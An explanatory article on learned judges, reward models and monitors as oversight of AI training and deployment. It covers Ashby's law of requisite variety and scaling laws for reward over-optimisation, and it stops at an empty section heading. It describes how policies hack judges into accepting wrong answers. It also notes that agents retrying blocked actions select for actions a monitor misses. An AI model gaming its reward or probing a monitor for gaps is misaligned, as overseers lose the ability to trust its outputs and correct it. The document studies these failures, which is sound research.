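# Learned judges and classifiers as adaptive oversight of optimising AI systems

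## Learned overseers and the systems they oversee

A learned overseer is a trained model that scores, flags or blocks the behaviour of another AI system. Developers use one, both during training and after release, where no simple program can tell good behaviour from bad. There is usually also an optimiser, meaning any process that searches for behaviour the overseer scores well.

In a small experiment with the simplest form of this arrangement, Wang (2026, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*) trained a language model with half a billion parameters to solve school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, a widely used problem set. The only reward came from a second language model, three times the size, which read each problem and proposed solution and judged, without an answer key, whether the final answer was correct. Before training, this judge accepted 68% of the small model's answers to 200 held-out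 problems, and 33% of the answers were right. After 150 training steps, the judge accepted nearly all of the answers, but only 9% were right. When Wang ran the same recipe with the answer key as the reward, accuracy was 32% after 150 steps, so training with the key barely changed it.

The errors a judge accepts can be quite ordinary. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. A somewhat larger model in the same study correctly gave Peter 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution.

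### What each kind of overseer reads and returns

The reward model is the standard overseer in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw language models into chat assistants. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a model that reads a prompt with a single response and returns a single number. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the fitting usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference:

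P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. A one-point lead for A corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers it, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected comparisons. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The scores therefore rank responses to a prompt but do not show whether even the best one is good. Lambert notes that most developers also discard how strongly a person preferred the chosen response.

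A process reward model scores a worked solution at the end of each step, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. Users have to combine those scores into one number, for instance by taking the average or the lowest. An outcome reward model predicts at every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the final answer will be correct. Its training labels record only whether the final answer is correct, so they don't mark faulty steps in a solution that reaches the right answer.

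An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to assess another model's output. *JudgePanel* (2026) formally describes it as reading an instruction and one or more candidate responses, writing out some reasoning and then returning a verdict. Many judges return a grade instead. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the judge reads the user's message, the response and a written rubric, then gives a score, which the formula (score − 1)/4 converts into a reward between 0 and 1.

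Other judges return a probability that the answer is correct, and the developer must choose a threshold for accepting it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that one judge, at the default threshold of 0.5, accepted 70–80% of an untrained model's answers, many of them wrong. They raised the threshold to above 0.98, so that only 35% passed, but the judge then rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, an answer it had given a probability of 0.96.

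Some judges also read a reference answer, which reduces their task to comparing two answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that without a reference, a judge can assess only whether an answer looks correct. Zhou trained a model on its own reference-free verdicts about arithmetic problems, in a format that left little room for reasoning. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. A reference helps but does not guarantee a correct verdict. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested judges that read the reference, and several often accepted replies containing no solution.

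An output classifier reads the user's request, the system's reply, or both, and returns the probability that the text falls into some category, such as instructions for making a weapon. If the probability is above a threshold, the surrounding software blocks the text or passes it to a person. An activation probe, usually a very simple classifier, instead reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. Yue and Vance fitted a linear probe to a model's activations on 750 labelled questions and used it to decide when that model should say "I don't know". On two of three question sets, the untrained model with its probe came within 0.4 points, on a 100-point scale, of the result of full training with the answer key. A monitor is a classifier or probe whose task is to catch one kind of bad behaviour.

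### The optimisers

In reinforcement learning the model in training is called the policy. It writes responses, the overseer scores them, and a policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares each score with the forecast of an additional learned model, the critic, and clips the ratio of new to old probabilities to discourage large steps. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of PPO that needs less memory, does without the critic. The policy answers each question several times, and each answer competes with the rest of its group. In the notation of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), answer i receives the advantage

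A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

An answer becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *OR Else* (2026) explains that the clipped objective carries over from PPO. The two algorithms therefore differ mainly in what they compare a score with.

The division by the standard deviation affects how GRPO responds to a judge that returns only yes or no. In a group of eight answers, the formula Lyu and colleagues use gives a lone accepted answer an advantage of about 2.5, while six accepted answers get about 0.5 each. GRPO thus pushes hardest towards a rare accepted answer, whether or not the judge was right to accept it. If the judge accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which is why *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) counts such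 uniform groups when it assesses a judge as a training signal. Wang's judge returned a graded score, so two accepted answers could still get different scores and training could continue.

Some optimisers leave a model's weights unchanged. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses, the overseer scores them, and the user receives only the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n selection alone can exploit a judge, as Zhou showed by using it to reproduce the gap between pass rate and accuracy on programming and competition mathematics. Prompt search varies the wording of a model's prompt and keeps the version that scores best.

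A deployed agent, which carries out a task over many actions, may search for gaps in its monitor even if nobody intended it to. If it tries another action whenever the monitor blocks one, its retries select for actions that the monitor misses. A human adversary who rewords a request after each refusal does the same deliberately. The person usually learns only whether the request went through, whereas a training algorithm receives a score for each of thousands of attempts.

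### Proxy, gold and distance

The score that the optimiser raises is the proxy reward. The gold reward is the true quality, or the stronger standard that stands in for it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the proxy gap for a prompt x and output y as

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

with r* for the true objective and r̃ for the proxy. Their explanation for the gap is compression. An evaluator has to squeeze many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score. If the fabricated one is easier to produce, optimisation drifts towards it. The name for the regime in which the proxy still rises while the gold reward falls is over-optimisation. Judge hacking is the case where a judge's acceptance rate goes up and the work does not improve.

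Experiments need a computable gold standard, which also has errors. Lyu and colleagues used a program that compares the final answer with the reference, and they hid its results from the policy. The program agreed with a hand audit on 195 of 200 responses. Wang inspected 300 answers that a judge had accepted but the gold rule had marked wrong, and found that the rule had misread 5.7% of them. Errors of that size are too small to explain a fall from 33% to 9%, but they would matter in a study reporting a difference of two or three points.

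KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over responses the trained policy writes, of

log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where π is the trained policy and π_ref the starting one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At 5 nats the trained policy's responses are, on a geometric average, about 150 times as likely under it as under the starting policy. Training steps are a poor ruler for comparing runs, since a step can be large or small, and KL partly corrects for this. In Wang's runs the half-billion-parameter model needed 5.0 to 7.3 nats under a judge of 3 billion parameters before the judge's false-positive rate had covered 30% of the distance from its starting value to 100%. The 1.5-billion model under the 7-billion judge needed 13.5 to 15.8 nats, in the two runs where Wang measured it.

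Many training recipes subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence between the policy being trained and the original policy. Yue and Vance set β to 0.2, while Wang and Lyu and colleagues used no penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to its original behaviour but does not correct the overseer's errors in judging behaviour within that range.

### Two meanings of a false positive

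"False positive" has opposite meanings for judges and monitors, because a judge is meant to detect good work and a monitor is meant to detect bad behaviour. A judge's false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it accepts as good. For a monitor or safety classifier, it is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. An optimiser exploits a judge's false positives or a monitor's misses. A monitor's false positives affect legitimate users, which limits how strict its threshold can be.

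For a judge, Zhou ties the quantities together in one identity:

pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. A rising pass rate alone doesn't show that answers have improved, because the judge may be accepting wrong answers more often.

Unlike these two rates, the area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the half-billion-parameter model's answers before training, Wang's 1.5-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.74 and the 7-billion-parameter judge had 0.885. With thresholds set to accept 80% of correct answers, the smaller judge also accepted 45% of wrong ones and the larger judge accepted 16%.

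### Fixed, frozen and updated

Wang kept those thresholds and the judges' weights fixed during training, but the policy's wrong answers changed. Over steps 101 to 150, the smaller judge accepted 99% of wrong answers and the larger one accepted 47%. An error rate measured before training therefore describes how a judge performs on the answers of one particular policy, which training then changes.

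This is why "learned" and "adaptive" need separating. A person writes a fixed rule and a program applies it, for example by comparing answers with a key or running a set of software tests. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walker whose reward combines survival, forward movement and a penalty for effort. Rules also have gaps, since a program that checks only final answers will reward a lucky guess even when the reasoning is invented.

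A frozen overseer is a learned model whose weights and thresholds stay fixed while the optimiser works. It can handle inputs for which nobody could write a rule, but its training ended before the optimiser began. The judges in Wang's experiment are frozen. Adding a rule to a frozen judge does not make it adaptive. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one known flaw in four runs, the policy exploited a different flaw in every run.

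An updated overseer is one that developers retrain on the optimiser's new behaviour, and only this kind counts as adaptive here. The retraining must add new information about which outputs are good. In Zhou's experiment, a single model wrote the answers and judged them, and training on its own verdicts changed its weights but gave it no new labels for which answers were right. Even when retraining does add new information, the outcome is uncertain. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. The general case for adaptation comes from cybernetics, where W. Ross Ashby showed that a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only as far as its own variety allows.

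The main question about learned overseers is whether their error on the system's current behaviour stays bounded as optimisation continues, and how many new labels that requires. The bound must be set in advance, well below the 100% that no error rate can exceed. It must cover wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected outputs together, since a judge that rejects everything has no false positives. The labels are gold verdicts on current outputs, from people or from some stronger standard. In arithmetic, an answer key supplies them with almost no effort. For most of the work that developers hand to learned overseers, each label takes expert time, and if every output needed one, the overseer would be redundant.

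## The law of requisite variety and the case for adaptive oversight

The idea that oversight must change as the overseen system changes has a mathematical source in the law of requisite variety. W. Ross Ashby, who helped found cybernetics, proved the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a book for biologists on regulation in machines and living things. Researchers now apply the law to AI agents, sometimes in a stronger form than Ashby proved.

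Ashby's regulator keeps a few essential variables within acceptable limits despite disturbances. In a heated water bath, the essential variable is the temperature, the acceptable range might be 36 to 37°C, and the disturbances include draughts and cold flasks. Variety is the number of distinguishable possibilities, or the logarithm of that number. A good regulator stops variety among the disturbances from becoming variety in the outcome. Ashby imagines a buyer who tests two baths for a day and compares their temperature records. The buyer can learn nothing about the day's draughts and flasks from the better bath's record.

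In AI oversight, the optimiser's outputs are the disturbances and the overseer's verdicts are the responses. The outcome is whatever reaches the user or, during training, whatever the training algorithm reinforces.

### Nine disturbances and three responses

Ashby's proof is a game between two players, D and R. D picks a row of a table, R sees the choice and picks a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome. R wants to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible. Ashby's table gives D nine moves and R three. Its columns stand here in the order in which R will first use them:

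| D's move | γ | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | f | f |
| 2 | f | k | e |
| 3 | a | m | k |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | c | q |
| 6 | m | h | h |
| 7 | d | j | d |
| 8 | j | a | p |
| 9 | h | l | n |

No letter occurs twice in the same column, so if R always plays the same column, D's nine moves produce nine different outcomes. R can reduce that number only by changing columns as D changes rows. Suppose R answers move 1 with γ and gets k. To get k again, R has to switch to α in row 2 and to β in row 3. By row 4, R has used all three columns, each of which contains k only once, so the outcome has to be a different letter. One letter can cover at most three rows, so nine rows need at least 9/3 = 3 letters.

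Three is only a lower limit, and R cannot reach it with this table. Row 4 contains only b, and row 5 contains only c and q, which appear in no other row. Rows 1, 6 and 7 have no letters in common, so R needs three more outcomes to cover them. The fewest outcomes R can achieve is five: k for the first three rows, b for row 4, c for row 5, h for rows 6 and 9, and j for rows 7 and 8.

For a table with r rows and c columns, the same reasoning gives at least r/c outcomes. In logarithms this becomes V_O ≥ V_D − V_R, where V_O, V_D and V_R are the varieties of the outcome, the disturbance and the regulator. In Ashby's words, "only variety in R can force down the variety due to D". For example, a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in brightness and distance needs a camera with at least twenty settings if all the negatives are to match.

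The law concerns only how letters can be arranged in a rectangular table, so, as Ashby points out, no new machine or material could overturn it. For the same reason, it applies only where the table meets the assumption that no column contains repeats.

### The same limit in bits

Ashby also proves the law for disturbances that arrive continually and with unequal probabilities. He uses entropy, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. H(X) measures, in bits, the average uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. The rule about columns becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), where E is the outcome: for a given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Then

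H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) = H(R,E) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

The first equality holds because both sides are the joint entropy of D and R. The final step holds because two variables together can't be more uncertain than the sum of their separate uncertainties. Rearranging gives the law:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

With nine equally likely disturbances, H(D) is 3.17 bits. With three equally frequent responses, H(R) is 1.58 bits. If R always responds to the same disturbance in the same way, H(R|D) is zero, and the outcome keeps at least 1.58 bits of uncertainty, the entropy of three equally likely results.

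Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015) note in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* that H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between the regulator and the disturbance, which is the information the regulator can use. The H(R|D) term matters for oversight because a judge that scores at random may have a great deal of variety, but its scores share no information with the outputs and so remove none of the uncertainty.

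Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd derived a related limit in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). They compared a controller that measures the system with one that acts blindly:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Here ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy that a controller with feedback achieves, ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without measurement, and I(X;C) is the information the controller gathers about the system's state. Feedback can remove at most one extra bit of entropy for every bit of information gathered. The open-loop term corresponds to a passive defence, such as the tortoise's shell in Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, which reduces many kinds of blow to almost nothing without any information about them. Ashby's opposite example is a fencer without armour, who has to watch an opponent closely.

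Both limits concern disorder, and an orderly outcome can still be a bad one. Girolami and colleagues point out that, in control generally, a reduction in entropy does not distinguish one perfectly definite state from another. In Wang's arithmetic experiment, the judge's verdict became almost constant even though most answers were wrong. Ashby assumes throughout his book that someone outside the system has already decided which variables matter and which of their values are acceptable. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on the evidence needed to oversee AI agents, adds that a legal requirement can serve as an essential variable in practice only if somebody makes it measurable, senses it through some channel, and connects the reading to a decision and an intervention.

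### Error control, cause control and models

A mouse that runs for its hole when the cat approaches reacts to the disturbance itself. A thermostat controlling a water bath can react to a cold flask only after the water has begun to cool, so Ashby calls it an error-controlled regulator. He shows that such a regulator can never be perfect, because its only information is the error it is supposed to remove. The more constant it keeps the temperature, the less information it gets about the disturbances. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby contrasted this with cause control, where the regulator gets its information directly from the disturbance and can in principle be perfect.

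*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) classifies an LLM judge that reads only a system's output as error-controlled, meaning that it responds to errors after they occur. Such a judge lacks the source documents or instructions that the output was supposed to follow, and in the paper's experiments, supplying this material mattered more than using a better judge. The classification depends on what counts as the outcome. If the outcome is harm to the user, a filter that reads a reply before the user does can prevent it, which makes the filter more like a regulator that acts before the error than one that corrects it afterwards.

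Retraining an overseer on its own mistakes is a more straightforward case of error control, because the old version has to misjudge some examples first. Ashby considers this acceptable when errors come in degrees. An animal gets thirsty and drinks long before it would die of thirst, so small errors supply the information that prevents large ones. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, rejects this reasoning for the most advanced systems and argues that partial safety does not exist where the stakes are existential. If the first serious failure could be irreversible, developers have to find the overseer's mistakes in tests, and the tests have to resemble real failures closely enough for what the overseer learns to apply to them.

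The "good regulator theorem" in Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, is narrower than the title suggests. It shows that the simplest regulator that minimises the entropy of the outcome maps each state of the system to one response. Several states may share a response if treating them alike does not increase that entropy.

Kumar and colleagues turn this into a condition on judges. Let w be the material that an output y was meant to respect, let a(y, w) be whether y is acceptable, and let h(w) be what the judge retains of w. The judge's view is adequate if it keeps apart any two bodies of material that call for different verdicts on the same output. In symbols:

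if a(y, w) ≠ a(y, w′) for even one y, then h(w) ≠ h(w′)

In one of their examples, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replies that the retrieved passages do not settle the question. The reply is right if the passages contain no prices and wrong if they give a price per square foot. However capable it is, a judge that sees only the reply must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

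Critics of the usual reading of the theorem object that it only requires a regulator to minimise the entropy of the outcome, so a regulator that brings about the same disaster every time can count as optimal. They also object that a lookup table from states to responses satisfies the theorem, which is a thin sense of "model". Kumar and colleagues report that later researchers, who proved a separate theorem about AI agents and world models, take the 1970 result to show only that an entropy-minimising agent has a deterministic policy. The theorem therefore cannot establish that an overseer must contain a working model of the optimiser. This dispute does not affect the adequacy condition, which follows from the fact that a judge cannot give different verdicts to cases it cannot tell apart. In the same study, most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues drew from the cybernetic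 theory failed.

### From the law to an argument for adaptation

The argument from Ashby's law to adaptive oversight usually runs as follows:

1. An optimiser generates an open-ended variety of behaviour.
2. A fixed list of rules can tell apart only finitely many cases.
3. Some bad behaviour will therefore get past the rules.
4. So the overseer must gain variety as the optimiser does.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* applies the law of requisite variety to agents that choose their own path through a task. It argues that a one-time audit is the wrong class of regulator if it is the only oversight, because it acts once while the agents continually generate new behaviour. The paper calls this a qualitative application of the law and explicitly says it is not a proof. That caution is justified because each step of the argument needs an assumption that the law does not supply.

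Only differences between outputs that call for different responses count towards the variety an overseer has to match. A model that chooses each of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500 possible replies, but most of the variety among them doesn't call for different responses. For example, a thousand paraphrases of the same wrong answer should all be rejected, so a judge that recognises the error needs only one response to them.

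*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) separates a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do. A flawed style of answer that a model produces once in a million replies is part of its intrinsic variety but hardly ever appears. If the judge accepts the flawed answers, reinforcement learning can make them common, and the overseer then faces a disturbance it seldom met before. Training can also make other behaviour rarer, so the optimiser's effective variety may change without growing. The distinction also applies to overseers. A judge may be able to recognise an invented citation when asked about it, yet miss it when the prompt mentions only style.

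Ashby stresses that disturbances often have less variety than they appear to. Suppose a water bath is disturbed 400 times in a year, each time in one of three ways. There are 3^400 possible sequences, but a machine with three responses, one for each disturbance, can handle them all. Ashby says that when a regulator's capacity is fixed, the only way to improve regulation is to discover some constraint on the disturbances, meaning some way in which they vary less than they seemed to. Developers can also impose constraints, such as a KL penalty during training or a short list of permitted tools after release, which reduce the variety that an overseer has to handle.

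An optimiser is harder to regulate than its variety alone would suggest, because it is drawn towards whatever the overseer scores well, including outputs scored well by mistake. An overseer that errs on one output in a thousand may soon face mostly that kind of output. The disturbances in Ashby's examples, such as a draught acting on a thermostat, are not selected for making the regulator fail, and his inequality has no term for such selection. He did connect regulation with contests between opponents, and noted that his table of outcomes is the same object as the pay-off matrix in game theory.

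A fixed list of rules can distinguish only finitely many cases, but this limit does not make it inferior to a learned overseer, which is also finite whether frozen or updated. A list of n yes-or-no tests separates at most 2^n cases, and any one of those cases can contain an unlimited number of outputs. A program that compares a final answer with an answer key sorts all possible answers into two groups, correct and incorrect, which is all that judging the final answer requires.

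Bad behaviour also doesn't necessarily get past a fixed list. A rule that permits ten known harmless actions and blocks everything else stops an unlimited range of harmful ones, but it also blocks every useful action outside the ten. Bad behaviour passes only if some group that the rules accept contains both good and bad outputs, and the optimiser reaches the bad ones. Whether this happens is an empirical question. The policies that Lyu and colleagues trained found new flaws once a rule blocked a known one, which supports the claim for those judges and tasks.

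### The veto

Ashby's bound assumes that the same response to different disturbances produces different outcomes. For example, the same camera exposure gives a different negative for a dark subject than for a bright one. The most important gap in the argument is that blocking does not meet this assumption, because the user receives the same refusal, or nothing, whatever the system wrote.

If a filter with two responses, pass and block, receives a million different outputs, at least 500,000 different outcomes would remain under Ashby's assumption, but a filter that blocks everything leaves only one.

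Ashby covers part of this case in an extension of the law. If each outcome occurs up to k times in a column, then

V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R

A column headed "block" contains the same outcome in every row, so k equals the total number of disturbances, log k equals V_D, and the right-hand side is no longer positive. The bound then rules out nothing, so it does not imply that an overseer with two responses must fail, however many strategies the optimiser has.

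A veto that blocks everything is useless because it loses the good outputs along with the bad. Every filter has the same two responses, pass and block, so its usefulness is limited by how well it can tell good outputs from bad. The verdict never needs more than one bit per output, but working out that bit can be as hard as doing the original task, for example when the judge must decide whether a long proof is valid.

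The law is commonly used to argue that unaided human oversight of AI agents fails structurally, as in *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026). The paper proposes a test: human variety, multiplied by the gain from supporting tools, must equal or exceed the agents' peak behavioural variety. This test suits operators who have to devise a different correction for each kind of behaviour. It is too strict for a reviewer who only approves or stops actions, because the same stop button works on any number of different bad actions. Such reviewers can still be overwhelmed by the number of actions awaiting approval, but that is a shortage of time and attention rather than variety. The framework also includes an entropy condition, which is too weak. It requires the overseer's entropy H(O) to be at least H(A) − H(A|O), where A is the agents' behaviour. The right-hand side is the mutual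 information between A and O, which can never exceed H(O), so even a useless overseer meets the condition.

Ashby describes a veto that resembles training against a judge more closely than his table game does. He couples a system to a regulator that receives only two signals, "good" and "bad". As long as the signal is "bad", the regulator keeps changing and disturbing the system. It stays where it is when the signal is "good", so the pair can come to rest only in a state that produces that signal. Ashby calls this process "hunt and stick". Old telephone exchanges used a simple version, in which a selector tried one line after another and stopped at the first free one.

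Reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no judge can settle much as Ashby's search does. Under GRPO, when the judge accepts every answer in a group, that group no longer changes the policy. Ashby's construction finds acceptable states because he wires it to signal "good" in every acceptable state and in no other. A judge is a learned, imperfect version of that wiring. If it accepts some wrong answers, training can settle on them as stably as on right ones. This is judge hacking, and giving the judge more possible responses would not by itself prevent it.

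### What an updated overseer has to gain

An overseer that passes or blocks outputs therefore has to keep separating good outputs from bad ones among whatever the optimiser currently produces, rather than match the number of the optimiser's strategies, as the original argument concluded. Extra variety helps only where it improves that separation. A judge that grades from 1 to 5 can send at most 2.32 bits per answer, and a 100-point scale would raise the limit to 6.64 bits, but a judge that cannot detect an invented proof will still misgrade it on the longer scale. When Kumar and colleagues varied how much information a judge's reports could convey, the results tracked the accuracy of the reports rather than their size in bits.

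Updating often adds no variety in Ashby's sense. The retrained model may have the same number of weights and return the same two verdicts, with only the boundary between them moved. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) defines a system's core as the elements that are identical at two points in time, and its periphery as those that differ. For neural networks, it puts the basic operations in the core and the weights and training data in the periphery. A frozen overseer's weights, however, stay the same during optimisation, so over that period they belong to its core. These terms help engineers record what has changed, but a change in the weights may make the overseer better or worse.

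Ashby warns that a regulator of fixed capacity can achieve only a limited amount of regulation, however cleverly someone rearranges it internally, so that capacity has to be allocated. In his example, an ecologist may have to choose between controlling viral and bacterial infections. An overseer of fixed size might face a similar trade-off if retraining it to catch new strategies makes it worse at catching old ones. The law shows that this limit exists but gives no way to calculate it for a particular neural network.

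The standard an overseer applies can also lack variety. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester (2019) apply the law to "ethical goal functions", which society would write, with help from science, to direct AI systems. They argue that such a function must model most people's ethical intuitions to avoid violating them. They consider classical utilitarianism too simple for this and propose checking a richer function through continuing feedback from society. The same point applies to reward models. If people distinguish an honest refusal from an evasive one but the reward model gives both the same score, retraining it on more of the optimiser's outputs will not help unless the new labels record the difference.

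Regulation can fail even when the regulator has ample variety. One of Ashby's exercises concerns an insect whose optic nerve has 100 fibres, each carrying 20 bits per second. The insect faces ten independent dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any second. The nerve can carry 2,000 bits per second and the dangers need at most 10, so the law permits a complete defence, but the insect may still fail to recognise a spider. Chin and colleagues likewise treat requisite variety as only one of four requirements for control. The others are the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and sufficient agreement between the goals of a system and those of its parts.

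The law also does not account for speed. In the table game, R always finishes responding before the outcome is determined, and Ashby acknowledges that many real regulators are too slow for this. His exercises include rates at which signals travel, but no rate at which a regulator acquires new distinctions.

Ashby's later remarks on design treat making a machine as communication from maker to machine, in which picking one design out of N requires log₂ N bits. If the correct decision rule is one of a million equally likely candidates, identifying it takes about 20 bits. A label of "good" or "bad" carries at most one bit, so developers need at least 20 labels. They will usually need many more, because a label on which all the candidates agree gives no information about which one is correct. Meanwhile, the optimiser keeps changing during the labelling. Developers have to measure how far it can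 go before a frozen overseer misleads it, and the answer depends on the overseer's size, the data behind it and the optimisation method.

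## How far a learned reward can be optimised before it misleads

A learned overseer makes errors even on the outputs of an untrained policy, and those errors need not do much harm. Suppose a reward model's score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed around zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the average gold reward of responses with proxy score c:

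E[gold | proxy = c] = c × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 is worth 1 on average, and a response that scores 4 is worth 2. The reward model overstates every gain, but picking the higher score still gives a better response on average. Over-optimisation begins when the gold reward starts to fall as the proxy rises. Wang's half-billion-parameter model reached this point. Zhou's model hacked its judge but did not strictly over-optimise, because its accuracy stayed level while the pass rate rose.

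Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four variants. The regressional variant is the case above, where selection picks up noise along with quality. In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes outputs outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for example, the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The causal variant involves a feature that accompanies quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, for instance, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In the adversarial variant, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues expect the extremal variant to explain most of the fall in their experiments. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and warned that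 their results might not hold for models that can.

### A gold model in place of people

Measuring when the gold reward starts to fall takes a very large number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used those labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

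In one of their examples, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the proxy had 12 million parameters. Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge's. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

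To describe the averages, Gao and colleagues measured the policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. They set the starting policy's average gold reward to zero and fitted one formula to each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the initial rise and β the decline. Each reward model has its own values for each method, and this β is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty. For best-of-n, the distance can be calculated directly because the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing from 1,000 responses corresponds to 5.9 nats and choosing from 60,000 to 10 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. They chose it because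 it fitted better than the alternatives they tried, and it can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

### Where the curves peak

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd. This is zero at

d = α/(2β)

where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

where the gold reward is β exp(α/β − 1).

As an example with made-up coefficients, if α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 147 responses per prompt. It drops to 0.6 at 9 nats, or about 22,000 responses, and the whole gain is gone at 16 nats. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.2 for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at 0.90 when d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.48, or 20 nats, and the whole gain is gone at 148 nats.

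The exponential makes the peak for reinforcement learning hard to predict. If β is 0.16 instead of 0.2, the best-of-n peak moves from 4 nats to 6.25, while the reinforcement-learning peak moves from 20 nats to 70. A developer who estimated β at 0.16 when it was 0.2, and trained to 70 nats, would end with a gold reward of 0.63 instead of 0.90. If α is zero or negative, the best-of-n curve never rises, as would happen with a judge that the optimiser exploits from the first step.

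Larger reward models had smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the gold reward fell. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the results, but going over the same comparisons four times did not. The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. On this evidence, a more capable policy does not over-optimise a frozen reward model at a lower KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes.

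A KL limit found with one optimisation method does not carry over to another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL.

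Direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference comparisons without first fitting a reward model, have the same problem. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data do not establish that the relationship is logarithmic.

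### Why proxies fail in principle

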